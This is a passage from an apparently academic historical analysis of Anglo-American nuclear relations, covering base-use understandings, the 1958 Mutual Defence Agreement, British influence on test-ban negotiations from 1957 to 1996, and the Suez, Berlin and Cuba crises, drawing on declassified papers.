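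"Joint decision" sounds like a right of consent, but the National Security Archive's *Consultation is Presidential Business* (2005), a collection of declassified papers on these understandings, calls the last phrase an escape clause. American officials nevertheless seem to have taken "joint decision" seriously in internal papers. The National Security Council's *Staff Study* (1952) quotes the communiqué and then refers to governments "whose consent is required before their bases can be used" for atomic strikes. Later in the decade, Eisenhower gave commanders advance authority to retaliate after a nuclear attack on the United States. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* notes that retaliation from friendly foreign territory remained subject to understandings with the countries concerned. The orders to Strategic Air Command, which would have flown the bombers, included the same condition.

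These papers were secret, so nobody writing them needed to flatter the British. They are good evidence that Washington thought it owed Britain a decision over the use of British airfields, but weak evidence of what a commander in East Anglia would have done with missiles approaching. The clearest peacetime test involved conventional bombs. In April 1986 the Reagan administration asked Margaret Thatcher to let American aircraft fly from Britain to attack Libya, and she agreed. A month later, when an MP asked what terms governed American conventional weapons in Britain, a minister referred him to the 1952 communiqué.

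Britain had this right because its location made it useful for American bases. In 1952, six years before the MDA, Truman's administration gave Canada the same "joint decision" language because it wanted bases there too.

In April 1958 Macmillan asked Eisenhower for something more formal than a communiqué. Robert Murphy of the State Department and Sir Patrick Dean, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, had a report ready by 7 June, less than a month before the signing of the MDA. The Murphy–Dean understanding covered American nuclear forces based in Britain and British forces that carried American warheads, according to *A matter of joint decision*, an article on its origins. It set out what would happen in the minutes available:

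- If circumstances permitted, the president and the prime minister would decide in a conference call.
- With longer warning of a Soviet attack, they might have time to consider striking first.
- With only short warning, from radar for instance, commanders could send their bombers up at once. The aircraft would fly to a set line and turn back unless they received definite orders to go on.

This was valuable to Britain because an American president was much less likely to bypass London by accident once both capitals knew who would telephone whom. But the report kept the proviso about circumstances and did nothing to stop a president from bypassing London on purpose. Richard Breithut, the State Department official who briefed Murphy, had written that "we can accept no limitation upon United States freedom of action". He added that the value of the British alliance made it essential to act together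 as far as possible.

Macmillan sought a greater say in 1960, when the Americans asked to base Polaris submarines at Holy Loch in Scotland. He suggested that the two governments decide jointly on any launch within a hundred miles of Britain. Eisenhower thought this impractical, but promised not to launch from British territorial waters without British consent, and elsewhere to take "every possible step to consult with Britain and other allies". The Pentagon then objected to making even that promise public, and Macmillan had to settle for what he called a "gentleman's agreement".

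If new American requests give a dependent ally its best opportunities, Britain should have got more than this. Perhaps Macmillan had already used up his leverage, since he was trying to buy Skybolt at the same time. The Americans also gave up very little by granting the right of consent he did get, because a submarine that can launch from the open sea does not need to fire from a Scottish loch.

The one case of physical control was Thor, an American missile that the two governments agreed in February 1958 to station in eastern England. Royal Air Force crews operated it, while an American officer held the key that armed the warhead. A launch required both the crew's key and the officer's, so each government could veto it. Britain's veto did not depend on interpretation or on who was president. But it applied only to these missiles, which had technical flaws, and the two governments readily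 agreed to remove them in 1963.

The experience of Canada and Italy shows why holding a physical key to a weapon gave an ally more control than a written agreement did. Canada negotiated a rule that American aircraft could not fire nuclear air-defence missiles over its territory without high-level Canadian approval. But American commanders already had advance authority to use such weapons in an emergency, which largely defeated the rule's purpose. Italy had a formal veto over the Jupiter missiles it hosted, but NATO's American commander had the practical power to use them in a crisis.

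Physical control therefore held best, though it lasted only five years and nobody tested it in war. Consent over the use of British bases held second best, because Washington kept recognising it for decades and Britain could close an airfield, at least in peacetime. Consultation on the use of American weapons anywhere else held less well. Presidents from Kennedy to Nixon confirmed the understandings whenever either country changed leader, and probably found this easy because the promises left them free to act. The Quebec Agreement's clause held worst. It gave Britain more than any later text and applied to every bomb everywhere, but it lasted less than five years.

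### What is in the MDA

The MDA itself does not set out the political bargain. In its first article, each government agrees to share information and transfer equipment if the supplier judges that this would help its own defence and not pose an unreasonable risk. The second article covers information for defence planning, training, assessing enemy forces, designing delivery systems and building military reactors. It also allows a government to share warhead design information if, after consulting the other, it decides that the recipient needs this to improve its own weapons. Further articles deal with a submarine reactor, secrecy and patents, and rule out the transfer of complete nuclear weapons.

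The treaty does not oblige the United States to consult Britain about using nuclear weapons, negotiating with Moscow or anything else in foreign policy, or oblige Britain to support American policy. Plesch may be right that Britain must broadly follow Washington in return for nuclear help, but the treaty's text does not support that claim.

In *The collapse and resurrection of the Anglo-American nuclear relationship, 1945-1958*, Holmes (2016) argues from newly released sections that the treaty created a biased relationship in which Britain gave up its aim of an independent deterrent. An unequal technical bargain would make Britain more dependent, but not necessarily subordinate.

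The treaty contains one consent right, similar to the third clause of the Quebec Agreement. Neither government may pass the other's information or equipment to a third country without permission. This probably restricts Britain more, because it has received more than it has given. For instance, Britain would need American permission to share American designs with France in any joint warhead work.

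The 1958 agreement gave Britain limited protection against a sudden cut-off. Either government could end the exchange of information only at the end of the first ten years or of a later five-year term, and only with a year's notice, so the other would have time to prepare. But the supplier decided what to share in each exchange, so it could reduce the flow without notice. The Americans restricted their help to basic technology from 1963 to 1971 while the treaty remained in force.

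### Access without a text

Defenders of the relationship can reply that it worked through constant conversation between British ministers, ambassadors and scientists and their American counterparts. Macmillan spoke to Kennedy by telephone repeatedly during the Cuban missile crisis, although no clause entitled him to those calls. On this view, the written agreements record only part of the relationship.

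The American papers offer some support for this. Acheson told Morrison in 1951 that it was "inconceivable" for the United States to enter a war without knowing whether it had allies. Jones concludes that this need for allied support gave British views "the capacity to exercise a restraining influence", even while Washington refused to be bound. British officials clearly did not think friendly access was enough. They approached the State Department a month before Kennedy's inauguration to make sure he would renew the understandings, and did much the same when Johnson succeeded him. They also wanted to protect their own autonomy, and at their request the version that Kennedy confirmed in February 1961 exempted British bombers carrying British weapons from the rule on joint decisions.

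The documents can establish what each government wanted beforehand, what it promised and whom it told. They are less reliable on what leaders said to each other in private, so the lack of a record is only weak evidence that a conversation did not happen. If British officials had given way completely over the minutes of 1950, the British record would have contained no trace of Truman's promise. Jones found that the State Department's published record of a National Security Council meeting in October 1953 left out everything about consulting the British on nuclear use.

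A lack of any effect on American officials is harder to explain away. If a prime minister had talked a president out of something, the officials about to carry it out would have needed new instructions, and some of those would probably have reached the files. Promises that stayed private had little force once the president who made them was no longer in office. Truman's administration had never heard of Roosevelt's promise at Hyde Park, and Eisenhower's gave no weight to Truman's.

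## British influence on nuclear test-ban talks, 1957–1996

Britain's best claim to have changed American nuclear policy rests on the campaign to ban nuclear tests. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground. Harold Evans, Macmillan's former press secretary, gave Macmillan much of the credit for prodding the Americans and starting the approach to Moscow that led to the treaty. Much of Macmillan's correspondence with Eisenhower and Kennedy is now public, so historians can often check what each leader wanted before the other's letter arrived.

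Fallout had made testing unpopular. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American papers. In 1954 an American bomb exploded with nearly twice the expected force, and its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

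### Testing until the bomb was secure

In 1957 Britain was an obstacle to a test ban. Its first hydrogen bombs had performed below expectations and it could not yet get American designs, so Macmillan's government refused to stop testing until it had a proven bomb and assured access to American data.

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests. In April Dulles told a panel of advisers that rejecting arms control could cost the United States major allies, including Britain. He wanted a suspension of testing, which would have looked odd if Britain had kept testing in the Pacific, so Washington needed Britain's cooperation. Dale's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that when Macmillan visited in June, Dulles told him that experts from the two countries could start talking before Congress had finished amending the Atomic Energy Act. The two governments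 signed the MDA a few weeks later.

The treaty allowed the Americans to share warhead designs but did not oblige them to, so Macmillan still had something to ask for in August, when Eisenhower wanted to announce a one-year suspension of nuclear tests. The foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, voiced doubts to Dulles. On 19 August Eisenhower (1958), in *Telegram 1913 to London*, promised Macmillan to be "as completely generous" with information as the law permitted. Macmillan's reply, *Message From Macmillan to Eisenhower*, accepted the assurance but dwelt on his heavy responsibility and Britain's twelve years of effort. Eisenhower was more specific in the State Department's *Telegram 1969 to London*, saying that he foresaw no difficulty in signing the certificate the law required and that technicians from both countries would meet the following Wednesday. Macmillan wrote back that he was greatly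 relieved.

On 20 August, Eisenhower and Lewis Strauss, who had just left the chairmanship of the Atomic Energy Commission and loathed the moratorium, agreed to give Macmillan the design information he wanted. They did so to assure British participation in the moratorium, according to Burr and Montford's summary of Strauss's note. Eisenhower had favoured sharing more with Britain since Sputnik, so he would probably have been fairly generous anyway. By holding out, Macmillan gained speed and an explicit promise.

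He had no such success with the moratorium itself. He asked Eisenhower to delay the announcement until the United Nations General Assembly opened. Dulles refused, explaining in *Telegram Dulte 2 From John Foster Dulles at USUN* that an announcement then would look like surrender to Soviet pressure. Eisenhower also rejected a 25-kiloton limit on tests, because nobody could measure yields precisely enough to comply with it. Eisenhower announced the suspension on 22 August. Britain finished its own test series in September, and the three powers opened negotiations in Geneva on 31 October.

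Macmillan used the American wish for a test moratorium to improve Britain's nuclear access, but he did not use that access to change the moratorium. Britain's clearest success was in the terms of American supply, as it would be at Nassau four years later.

Some historians take the cynical view that Britain took up arms control once it had its hydrogen bomb and American help, and so had little to lose. Moore, in *'So sophisticated and so barbarous'*, disputes this using the archives of the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston. He finds that Britain was always reluctant to test, and that even the laboratory worked to support a ban. Ashton thinks electoral calculation only partly explains Macmillan's support for arms control, since Macmillan agonised about the arms race in private as well as in public. Britain still tested in 1957 and 1958, but if Moore and Ashton are right about the years that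 followed, London then wanted a ban more than Washington did, which raises the question of whether it influenced American policy.

### The inspection quota and Camp David

The Geneva negotiators spent most of their time on how to distinguish underground tests from earthquakes. Scientists from both sides had concluded in the summer of 1958 that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Some tremors would remain ambiguous, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites, but the Soviets wanted a veto over such visits. Hans Bethe, an American physicist who favoured a ban, worried in November that the British would settle for much less than Washington would, since they regarded any controls the Soviets accepted as "gravy".

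In January 1959 the Americans announced new data suggesting that far more earthquakes would look like bombs. The Air Force office that analysed the data had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but nobody discovered this for years. Macmillan went to Washington in March and urged Eisenhower to keep these technical arguments out of the talks and, if he had to break with Moscow, to make the break over the veto. He also opposed leaving underground tests legal, because other countries could use them to develop a bomb. The next month Eisenhower nevertheless proposed starting with an atmospheric ban and dealing with underground tests later. This was close to what John McCone, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had wanted, and Macmillan supported it.

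Macmillan seems to have had more effect on Khrushchev. During a visit to Moscow early in 1959 he mentioned possible numbers of inspections a year, from twelve down to three. He later insisted that he had done so casually, to illustrate an argument. But in May Khrushchev wrote to Eisenhower proposing an agreed number of visits, which would make a veto unnecessary. The quota helped the negotiators get past the veto problem, but the two sides then haggled over the number for four years. Macmillan could raise the idea because Britain was one of the three parties to the talks. It had that place because it had tested bombs, and American warhead data had little to do with it.

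In February 1960 Eisenhower proposed a treaty that would ban every test except small underground ones. The Soviets accepted in March, provided that all three powers also suspended the small tests for a time. McCone and the Pentagon objected. Macmillan flew to the United States, and at Camp David on 29 March he and Eisenhower announced that they would accept a suspension of limited length once the treaty was signed.

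Eisenhower had already overruled McCone at a White House meeting on 24 March, before Macmillan arrived. Macmillan's visit may have made it harder for the president to retreat, but it did not change his mind. The visit is better evidence of British autonomy than of British influence, since Macmillan pleaded for a test ban and asked for Skybolt on the same trip.

The three leaders were to settle the number of inspections and the length of the suspension at a summit in Paris that May. On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed. Macmillan still believed in 1962 that they could have had a treaty banning all but the smallest tests.

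### Christmas Island

The Soviet Union ended the testing moratorium on 1 September 1961 and then exploded about fifty bombs. Kennedy ordered underground tests within days, but assured Macmillan that he was not considering an early return to atmospheric testing. Macmillan's reply, quoted in a note to *Telegram From the Department of State*, welcomed this and called atmospheric testing "a much larger question". By the end of November, Kennedy's advisers had a list of 27 atmospheric tests for the following spring.

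The Americans lacked a good place to hold the tests. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, expected an outcry about fallout in milk if they used Nevada, and Kennedy told the planners to assume that Eniwetok, an American test site in the Pacific, would be unavailable. Christmas Island, where Britain had tested its hydrogen bombs, was the obvious choice. But on 1 December Kennedy ordered preparations for the series "both with and without Christmas Island", according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*. The fallback was to drop the bombs from aircraft and take measurements from American-controlled Johnston Island, so a British refusal would have made the tests harder but would not have prevented them.

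Kennedy also wanted Britain's political support if he decided to test. *Objectives and Scope Paper Prepared in the Department of State* (1961), written for his meeting with Macmillan in Bermuda that December, listed this support among its objectives. According to the paper, the Americans would have to convince Macmillan that testing was militarily necessary so that he could convince the British public.

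Kennedy's own staff doubted that the tests were needed. Harold Brown, then the Pentagon's research director, argued that they were justified, mainly because nobody understood how high-altitude nuclear explosions would affect missiles and radar. Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, answered that they were "not critical or even very important" to American military strength. On 8 January 1962, a White House staff meeting discussed testing only underground. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1962), Carl Kaysen, one of Bundy's deputies, suggested using such a decision to "sandbag the British" into giving up Christmas Island anyway, in case it was needed.

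Washington wanted something new from Macmillan, and American officials disagreed among themselves. Both circumstances should help a dependent ally. At Bermuda on 21 December, Macmillan compared the arms race to a rogue elephant and asked for one more approach to Khrushchev before anyone tested. Kennedy called himself a "great anti-tester", but said he would prepare to test, and then test, unless there was serious progress on Germany or disarmament. He also asked whether Britain wanted to offer Christmas Island or the United States should plan alone.

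The next day Macmillan gave away most of his leverage. He told Kennedy that if his Cabinet approved the use of the island in principle, it would be unreasonable for Britain to have a veto over the tests when the two leaders disagreed. His *Letter from Prime Minister Macmillan to President Kennedy, January 5* added that Britain would feel "morally bound" to support the tests whether or not it lent the island. It also asked for a joint disarmament initiative and full consultation before any test took place there. A British Embassy memorandum of 19 January confirmed that neither government would obstruct the other. It anticipated that people would ask who would make the final decision, and proposed that the two leaders obscure the answer as far as possible.

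Kennedy joined Macmillan in writing to Khrushchev on 7 February, and both foreign ministers attended the opening of the Geneva disarmament conference in March. Consultation on the tests went less well. On 27 February, in his *Letter From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan*, Kennedy told Macmillan that he planned to announce the test series in two days and begin it around 15 April. Macmillan complained mildly of the short notice. He asked Kennedy to delay the speech by a day or two, start the tests on 3 May, and publicly offer a comprehensive treaty. Kennedy spoke a day later than planned, and the first test took place on 25 April. He had already planned to say that he would sign a properly verified treaty before Macmillan made his request.

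In March Macmillan reminded Kennedy that, as he understood their bargain, the island could not be used without another attempt at a treaty. His message, reproduced in *Tosec 95 to Geneva, March 21*, enclosed a draft appeal to Khrushchev. The two governments issued a joint appeal in April, but by then Macmillan expected it to fail. He wanted Khrushchev to reject inspection in public, "so that the whole world will realise why the tests must go on".

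Kennedy would have tested even without Christmas Island. He would probably also have made some disarmament gesture, since he had suggested at Bermuda that he could combine one with the decision to test. In return for the island, Britain got the joint letters, a promise from both leaders to involve themselves personally, and a few adjustments to timing. It also got to test underground in Nevada, starting that March, so part of what it received was again nuclear access.

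Macmillan seems to have partly agreed with the decision he was trying to postpone, which may explain why he asked for so little. His chief nuclear scientist, Sir William Penney, had warned at Bermuda that the Americans could fall behind within two or three years if the Soviets alone went on testing. Macmillan also told Kennedy that people in Britain highly valued a wartime partnership. He may have feared for Britain's nuclear supply, though he does not say so in the letters.

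### The letter of March 1963

By January 1963 American officials were discussing a test ban with the Soviets without the British, even though Britain had been a party to the negotiations for more than four years. Macmillan asked to join the talks, and Kennedy agreed the same day.

The number of inspections was now the main dispute. The West had come down from twenty a year to seven, and Khrushchev had gone up from none to three. Macmillan thought the remaining gap absurd, and his thirteen-page *Letter from Macmillan to President Kennedy, March 16* tried to show why. He assumed about 25 unexplained tremors a year in the Soviet Union. If one of them were a secret test and inspectors chose their sites at random, *n* inspections would find it with a probability of *n*/25. That gives 28 percent for seven inspections and 12 percent for three. Macmillan added that a series of tests would be easier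 to catch. If three of the 25 tremors were bombs, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − [(25 − *n*)(24 − *n*)(23 − *n*)] / (25 × 24 × 23).

| Inspections a year | Chance of finding a single secret test | Chance of finding at least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 28% | 65% |
| 5 | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 12% | 33% |

Whether the difference mattered depended on how much risk of detection would deter Khrushchev. Macmillan thought exposure would harm the Soviets so much that they would hesitate to cheat even if they were unlikely to be caught. An American senator who assumed the opposite could see from the same figures that three inspections would usually miss a violation.

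Macmillan wanted to settle at about five inspections. Kennedy was privately willing to consider five if the Soviets accepted proper arrangements for them. Macmillan admitted that a public offer of five would be very bad for Kennedy politically if Khrushchev turned it down, so he listed other ways to proceed, including a three-way summit and sending Averell Harriman or Robert Kennedy to sound Khrushchev out. He also proposed adding an agreement against spreading nuclear weapons, which he hoped would attract the Soviets because it would keep the weapons out of German hands.

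Kennedy's reply in late March, *Message From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan*, was discouraging on most points. He thought Khrushchev had too many troubles at home and with China to make a further concession yet, and that an abrupt move on the number of inspections might backfire. He disliked tying one hard problem to another, and he did not want a summit just to settle an inspection quota. But he agreed that inspections might be spread flexibly over several years, and he enclosed a draft of a joint letter to Khrushchev.

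Macmillan and Kennedy argued for two weeks over how strongly the letter should hint at a summit. Macmillan thought a meeting of leaders could break a deadlock. Kennedy remembered the failed Paris summit of 1960 and wanted a meeting only when agreement was very likely. Bundy complained that Macmillan's redraft contained "a little more summitry" than the original. Kennedy sent back his own version, *Telegram From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan*, and Macmillan accepted it.

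The joint letter of 15 April, sent to Moscow in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State* (1963), offered to send "very senior representatives" to talk to Khrushchev directly. He agreed in June. On 10 June Kennedy announced the talks in a speech at American University and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests. Khrushchev later called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt.

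This is the strongest evidence for British influence. Kennedy had been inclined to wait, but he wrote after Macmillan pressed him. The nuclear connection helped indirectly. Macmillan justified his letter by citing his 1962 promise to Khrushchev that he would be personally involved, which he had made as part of the initiative that accompanied the loan of Christmas Island.

Without Kennedy and Macmillan's joint letter, a senior American would probably still have been in Moscow that summer, quite possibly without a British colleague. On 6 April, while the two leaders were still drafting it, an American official suggested to the Soviet ambassador that the president might send a personal envoy, and named Harriman and Robert Kennedy among the possibilities. A private *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* made the offer five days later, without mentioning any British participation.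 That exchange led to a date of 28 July for Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, to arrive in Moscow. The idea may have come from a letter in which Macmillan had suggested two of the same names three weeks before, but the papers do not show who thought of it first.

### Harriman and Hailsham in Moscow

Macmillan chose Lord Hailsham, a lawyer and Cabinet minister, to accompany Harriman. The two delegations met in London on 12 July. Harriman (1963), in *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*, reported that Macmillan had agreed to tell Hailsham to support the American position wherever the two sides disagreed. Hailsham questioned parts of the American draft, but admitted that his orders were to accept whatever the Americans and Soviets agreed on for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Macmillan also agreed that Harriman could see Khrushchev alone about China,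 and himself suggested leaving Hailsham out of talks on Laos and Cuba.

Harriman may have exaggerated a little how obliging his host was, but the British government that gave these instructions had decided that a treaty mattered more than its own part in writing it. Britain took part in the Moscow talks having agreed beforehand not to oppose the Americans there. It gave up fairly little by agreeing to this, because by then the two governments wanted much the same treaty.

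Khrushchev ended the argument over the number of inspections on 15 July by withdrawing his offer to allow them. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Harriman and Hailsham replied that they would prefer a comprehensive ban but would accept one limited to the atmosphere, space and the sea. The negotiators finished in ten days.

### What moved in 1963

The Americans had proposed a ban of this kind in 1959, 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev rejected it each time and kept refusing until the late spring of 1963, so the treaty became possible mainly because he changed his mind. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China, which had fallen out with Moscow and was preparing to test a bomb. Macmillan's persistence may have made it easier for Khrushchev to agree, but it did not cause the Soviet quarrel with China.

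Kennedy also had good reasons of his own to sign a test ban, even without Macmillan's encouragement. He feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and the prospect of a Chinese bomb alarmed him most. His advisers hoped that a treaty would raise the pressure on China to stop, or at least isolate it. Eastwood (2019), in *Selling the nuclear state*, emphasises domestic politics instead, arguing that the limited ban calmed Americans' fears about their safety while letting weapons development continue underground.

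Macmillan had wanted a comprehensive treaty, but the Senate limited his influence, because any treaty needed a two-thirds majority there. Open opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff would probably have sunk the treaty, and although Macmillan could write to the president, he had nothing to offer the Joint Chiefs. In April 1963 they argued that only energetic testing "in all environments" would preserve American superiority. They accepted the limited ban after Kennedy met their conditions on further testing and better monitoring, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

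An offer of five inspections early in 1963 might not have produced a comprehensive ban, though Macmillan evidently thought it worth trying. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was, which suggests that he objected to more than the number of inspections. Even if Macmillan had completely persuaded Kennedy, a treaty would still have needed Soviet agreement and Senate approval, and neither was assured.

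The claim that Macmillan was decisive is therefore too strong. He got Kennedy to approach Khrushchev sooner, probably by weeks or months, and helped choose the form of the approach. That meets the definition of influence, but it concerns procedure more than the content of the treaty. Studies that concentrate on the Kennedy years, such as Oliver's *Kennedy, Macmillan and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1961-63* (1997), also cover a period when Britain already had its hydrogen bomb and its American designs. Britain had been much less eager for a test ban in 1957, when it had neither.

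### Seismic stations, 1977–80

President Carter revived the proposal for a comprehensive ban, and the same three governments opened talks in Geneva in October 1977. Britain was again a full party, and James Callaghan's government supported a treaty. But Britain now did all its nuclear testing in Nevada, and it carried out several tests there during the talks.

The Soviets had become more flexible about verification and had accepted in principle automatic seismic stations on their territory. They then asked each of the three powers to host ten. Britain would have had to put most of its ten in scattered overseas territories. It offered a single station, at Eskdalemuir in southern Scotland. It had a sensible case, since the stations were expensive and nobody seriously expected Britain to test in secret. The Soviets replied, in effect, that an equal party should accept equal obligations. Margaret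 Thatcher's government, which took office in May 1979, also refused to accept more than one station.

A more accommodating Britain would have removed one Soviet complaint, but probably would not have produced a treaty. The American weapons laboratories and the Joint Chiefs opposed a long ban because they doubted they could keep warheads reliable without testing. During 1978 Carter retreated from a treaty of unlimited length to one of five years and then three. He also gave priority to SALT II. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan there was little chance of agreement. The talks stopped in November 1980, and Reagan did not resume them.

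Britain did not reverse Carter's retreat, and may not have tried very hard, since Aldermaston had ageing warheads too. Taking part in the negotiations gave it only the power to obstruct. The episode counts against the view that Britain was subordinate, because Thatcher held out over the stations in the same months in which she was asking Carter for Trident, and she still got the missile. Her refusal presumably annoyed American negotiators, but it was fairly safe because so many people in Washington already disliked the treaty.

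### How Congress ended British testing

Britain conducted its last nuclear test in Nevada in November 1991. The Soviet Union had announced a moratorium the month before, and France suspended its tests in April 1992. US Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell sponsored an amendment to stop American testing for nine months. The amendment then allowed at most fifteen tests, mainly to make warheads safer, and banned testing from the end of September 1996 unless another country tested. President George H. W. Bush opposed the restrictions but signed them into law on 2 October 1992 because they were part of a spending bill he wanted.

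John Major's government told Washington that it wanted to continue testing. The amendment allowed Britain up to one test a year out of the American total, if the president approved, which suggests that someone in Congress had considered Britain's interests. But Bill Clinton extended the moratorium in July 1993 and never lifted it. Britain had no other test site, so it could not use the allowance.

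By the counterfactual test, British influence clearly did not change the outcome here. London wanted to keep testing and the Bush administration largely agreed, but American policy still moved against testing. Britain then had to stop because it relied on an American test site. It lost autonomy, but this was not subordination, because ministers did not give up testing to protect the nuclear supply and Congress was not trying to discipline Britain.

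The contrast with 1962 owes much to the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which Macmillan had worked for. Washington had valued Christmas Island as a site for atmospheric tests. Once the three powers had banned those tests, the island was useful only as insurance. Macmillan had told Kennedy in August 1962 that Britain could keep it on a care and maintenance basis in case the Russians cheated, though the two governments would have to discuss reopening it, which they never needed to do. The treaty thus left Britain with no test site that the Americans wanted and a lasting need for theirs in Nevada.

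By 1992 the decision had also moved to senators, whom British governments were badly placed to persuade. Macmillan had written to a president who liked him, and his ambassador, David Ormsby-Gore, had spent three years negotiating in Geneva and had Kennedy's trust. In 1992 the president and the weapons laboratories were already on Britain's side, so persuading them gained it nothing. The senators who mattered answered to American voters, many of whom saw little point in testing after the Cold War. Congress had removed Britain's atomic privileges in 1946 while thinking mostly about other things, and it made its 1992 decision similarly.

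Britain had also found it easier to help Washington do what some American officials already wanted than to stop Washington from doing it. Macmillan's requests in 1962 and 1963 suited Wiesner and Kaysen, who doubted the need for atmospheric tests, and Kennedy could grant most of them without giving up much. Clinton could have satisfied Major only by allowing nuclear tests that many in his party opposed, just as the United States was trying to persuade other countries to give up testing.

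Britain adjusted to the American position during the negotiations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which began in Geneva in January 1994. It wanted the treaty to permit safety tests in exceptional circumstances, but dropped the idea in April 1995. In August Clinton announced his support for a ban on nuclear explosions of any size, and Britain endorsed the ban in September.

Britain did get its way on one important clause of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Together with Russia and China, it insisted that the treaty should not take effect until India, Pakistan and Israel had ratified it, while the United States would have accepted a looser rule. The final text requires ratification by 44 named states, including those three. American nuclear help hardly explains this success, because Russia and China wanted the same clause and no treaty was possible without them. Britain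 signed in September 1996 and ratified in 1998. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and it has still not entered into force.

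## British influence in Cold War crises

Macmillan had years to press for a test ban. But in a crisis a president may decide secretly and within days, so an ally's advice can easily arrive after the decision. Nuclear access might still have helped Britain if it gave British officials early warning, or a hearing while the Americans were still deciding.

### Suez, 1956

When Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in July 1956, Anthony Eden, by then prime minister, wanted to take it back, by force if necessary. He expected the United States at least not to oppose him, although Eisenhower warned him against force in several letters. Eden then hid from Washington the plan he had made with France and Israel. Israel attacked on 29 October, and British and French troops landed a week later.

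Investors sold sterling, and Britain needed the International Monetary Fund's help to defend the exchange rate. The Eisenhower administration would not support a loan while the operation continued. Macmillan, then chancellor of the exchequer, had been one of the keenest supporters of the attack, but he now told the Cabinet that Britain could not afford to go on. Britain accepted a ceasefire on 6 November and agreed in early December to withdraw. It then received the money quickly.

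Suez is close to a pure case of Hirschman's influence effect. Britain stood to lose a great deal, while the Americans lost little by withholding a loan. Nuclear supply played little part, because Britain had no American warhead designs to lose. Holmes finds that existing military talks on nuclear matters continued despite the quarrel. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes an informal American approach in July 1956 about basing intermediate-range missiles in Britain. Suez interrupted the missile talks, but by March 1957 the missile, Thor, had become a means of repairing relations, and Macmillan and Eisenhower agreed in principle at Bermuda to base it in Britain.

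Britain therefore gave way to US pressure within days, at a time when it had no American nuclear supply to protect. Any later British caution might as easily come from the memory of 1956 or worry about the pound as from fear of losing Polaris or Trident.

### Berlin, 1958–61

In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin and threatened to hand control of the access routes to East Germany if they did not. Macmillan feared that a dispute over a road convoy could end in nuclear war and wanted the leaders to negotiate. He told Eisenhower that he was going to Moscow and went in February 1959, although Eisenhower and Dulles were unenthusiastic and Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, was furious.

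The MDA was then seven months old, and a government afraid of losing its new supply might not have made the trip. The Americans did not punish Macmillan for going, and in May the two governments widened the treaty to cover transfers of nuclear material and warhead parts.

Macmillan's influence on the Berlin crisis is harder to find. The Soviet deadline lapsed while the foreign ministers were talking in Geneva, but Eisenhower still refused a summit without progress there. In July 1959 he invited Khrushchev to the United States on his own initiative, opening the kind of talks Macmillan had urged, but without the British. After Khrushchev renewed his threat in 1961, Kennedy, like Macmillan, favoured negotiation, while de Gaulle and Adenauer resisted it. But Kennedy had his own reasons for wanting to avoid a war over Berlin, so crediting Macmillan with Kennedy's policy would require evidence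 that Kennedy had changed his mind.

The British government was well informed throughout the Berlin crisis. From April 1959, British, French and American officers planned together for a Soviet blockade of the city. Britain was included because it was an occupying power. France was included on the same basis, although it had no American nuclear help.

### Cuba: what London wanted and when it knew

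Before October 1962 the British government thought the Americans were overexcited about Cuba. Dean Rusk and then Kennedy asked Lord Home, the foreign secretary, to help restrict trade, but Macmillan had just instructed Home that there was "no reason for us to help the Americans on Cuba". *Modifying "a very dangerous message"* (Catterall, 2014), the fullest account from the British files, adds that on 2 November the Americans asked Britain to break off diplomatic relations with Castro, and that Britain quickly refused.

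Britain was waiting for Skybolt that autumn, so if fear of losing the missile was shaping its policy, London should have been especially careful not to offend Washington. An embargo on Cuba would have cost Britain almost nothing in trade, since its exports there were tiny, though ministers did worry about a political row at home. Their easy refusal of the embargo suggests they saw very little risk to the missile.

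Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles on 16 October, and British intelligence officials visiting Washington heard three days later. On 21 October Kennedy asked David Ormsby-Gore, the British ambassador and an old friend, to come unseen to the White House. Ormsby-Gore's *Washington telegram No 2636 to Foreign Office* (1962) records that Kennedy described two courses, an air strike the next morning or a blockade, and asked which was right. Ormsby-Gore said that few people abroad would think an air strike justified and that the Soviets might use it as cover for moving against Berlin. He preferred the blockade. Kennedy replied that he and his colleagues had come to the same conclusion.

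Kennedy had chosen the blockade, which he called a quarantine, the day before that conversation, so the first half of it is weaker evidence of British influence than it seems by itself. He may have wanted to know how the decision would look to a sympathetic foreigner, and Ormsby-Gore's answer probably reassured him.

Macmillan got official word late that night. The American ambassador, David Bruce, briefed him at noon on Monday with Chester Cooper, an intelligence officer who had flown in with the evidence. Bruce had also promised him a draft of Kennedy's speech to comment on, but according to *Excerpt from Ambassador Bruce's diary, October 21–25* (1962), the text did not arrive until about seven in the evening. It came over the private line between Macmillan and Kennedy, and Bruce had "the humiliation" of getting his copy from the British. Kennedy spoke at midnight, London time. During the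 day Macmillan had considered trying to stop him, but he decided it was impossible and "did not make the effort".

Dean Acheson briefed de Gaulle that Monday, and another envoy briefed Adenauer in the evening. Britain had heard roughly a day earlier, through Ormsby-Gore's friendship with the president.

### The quarantine line and the photographs

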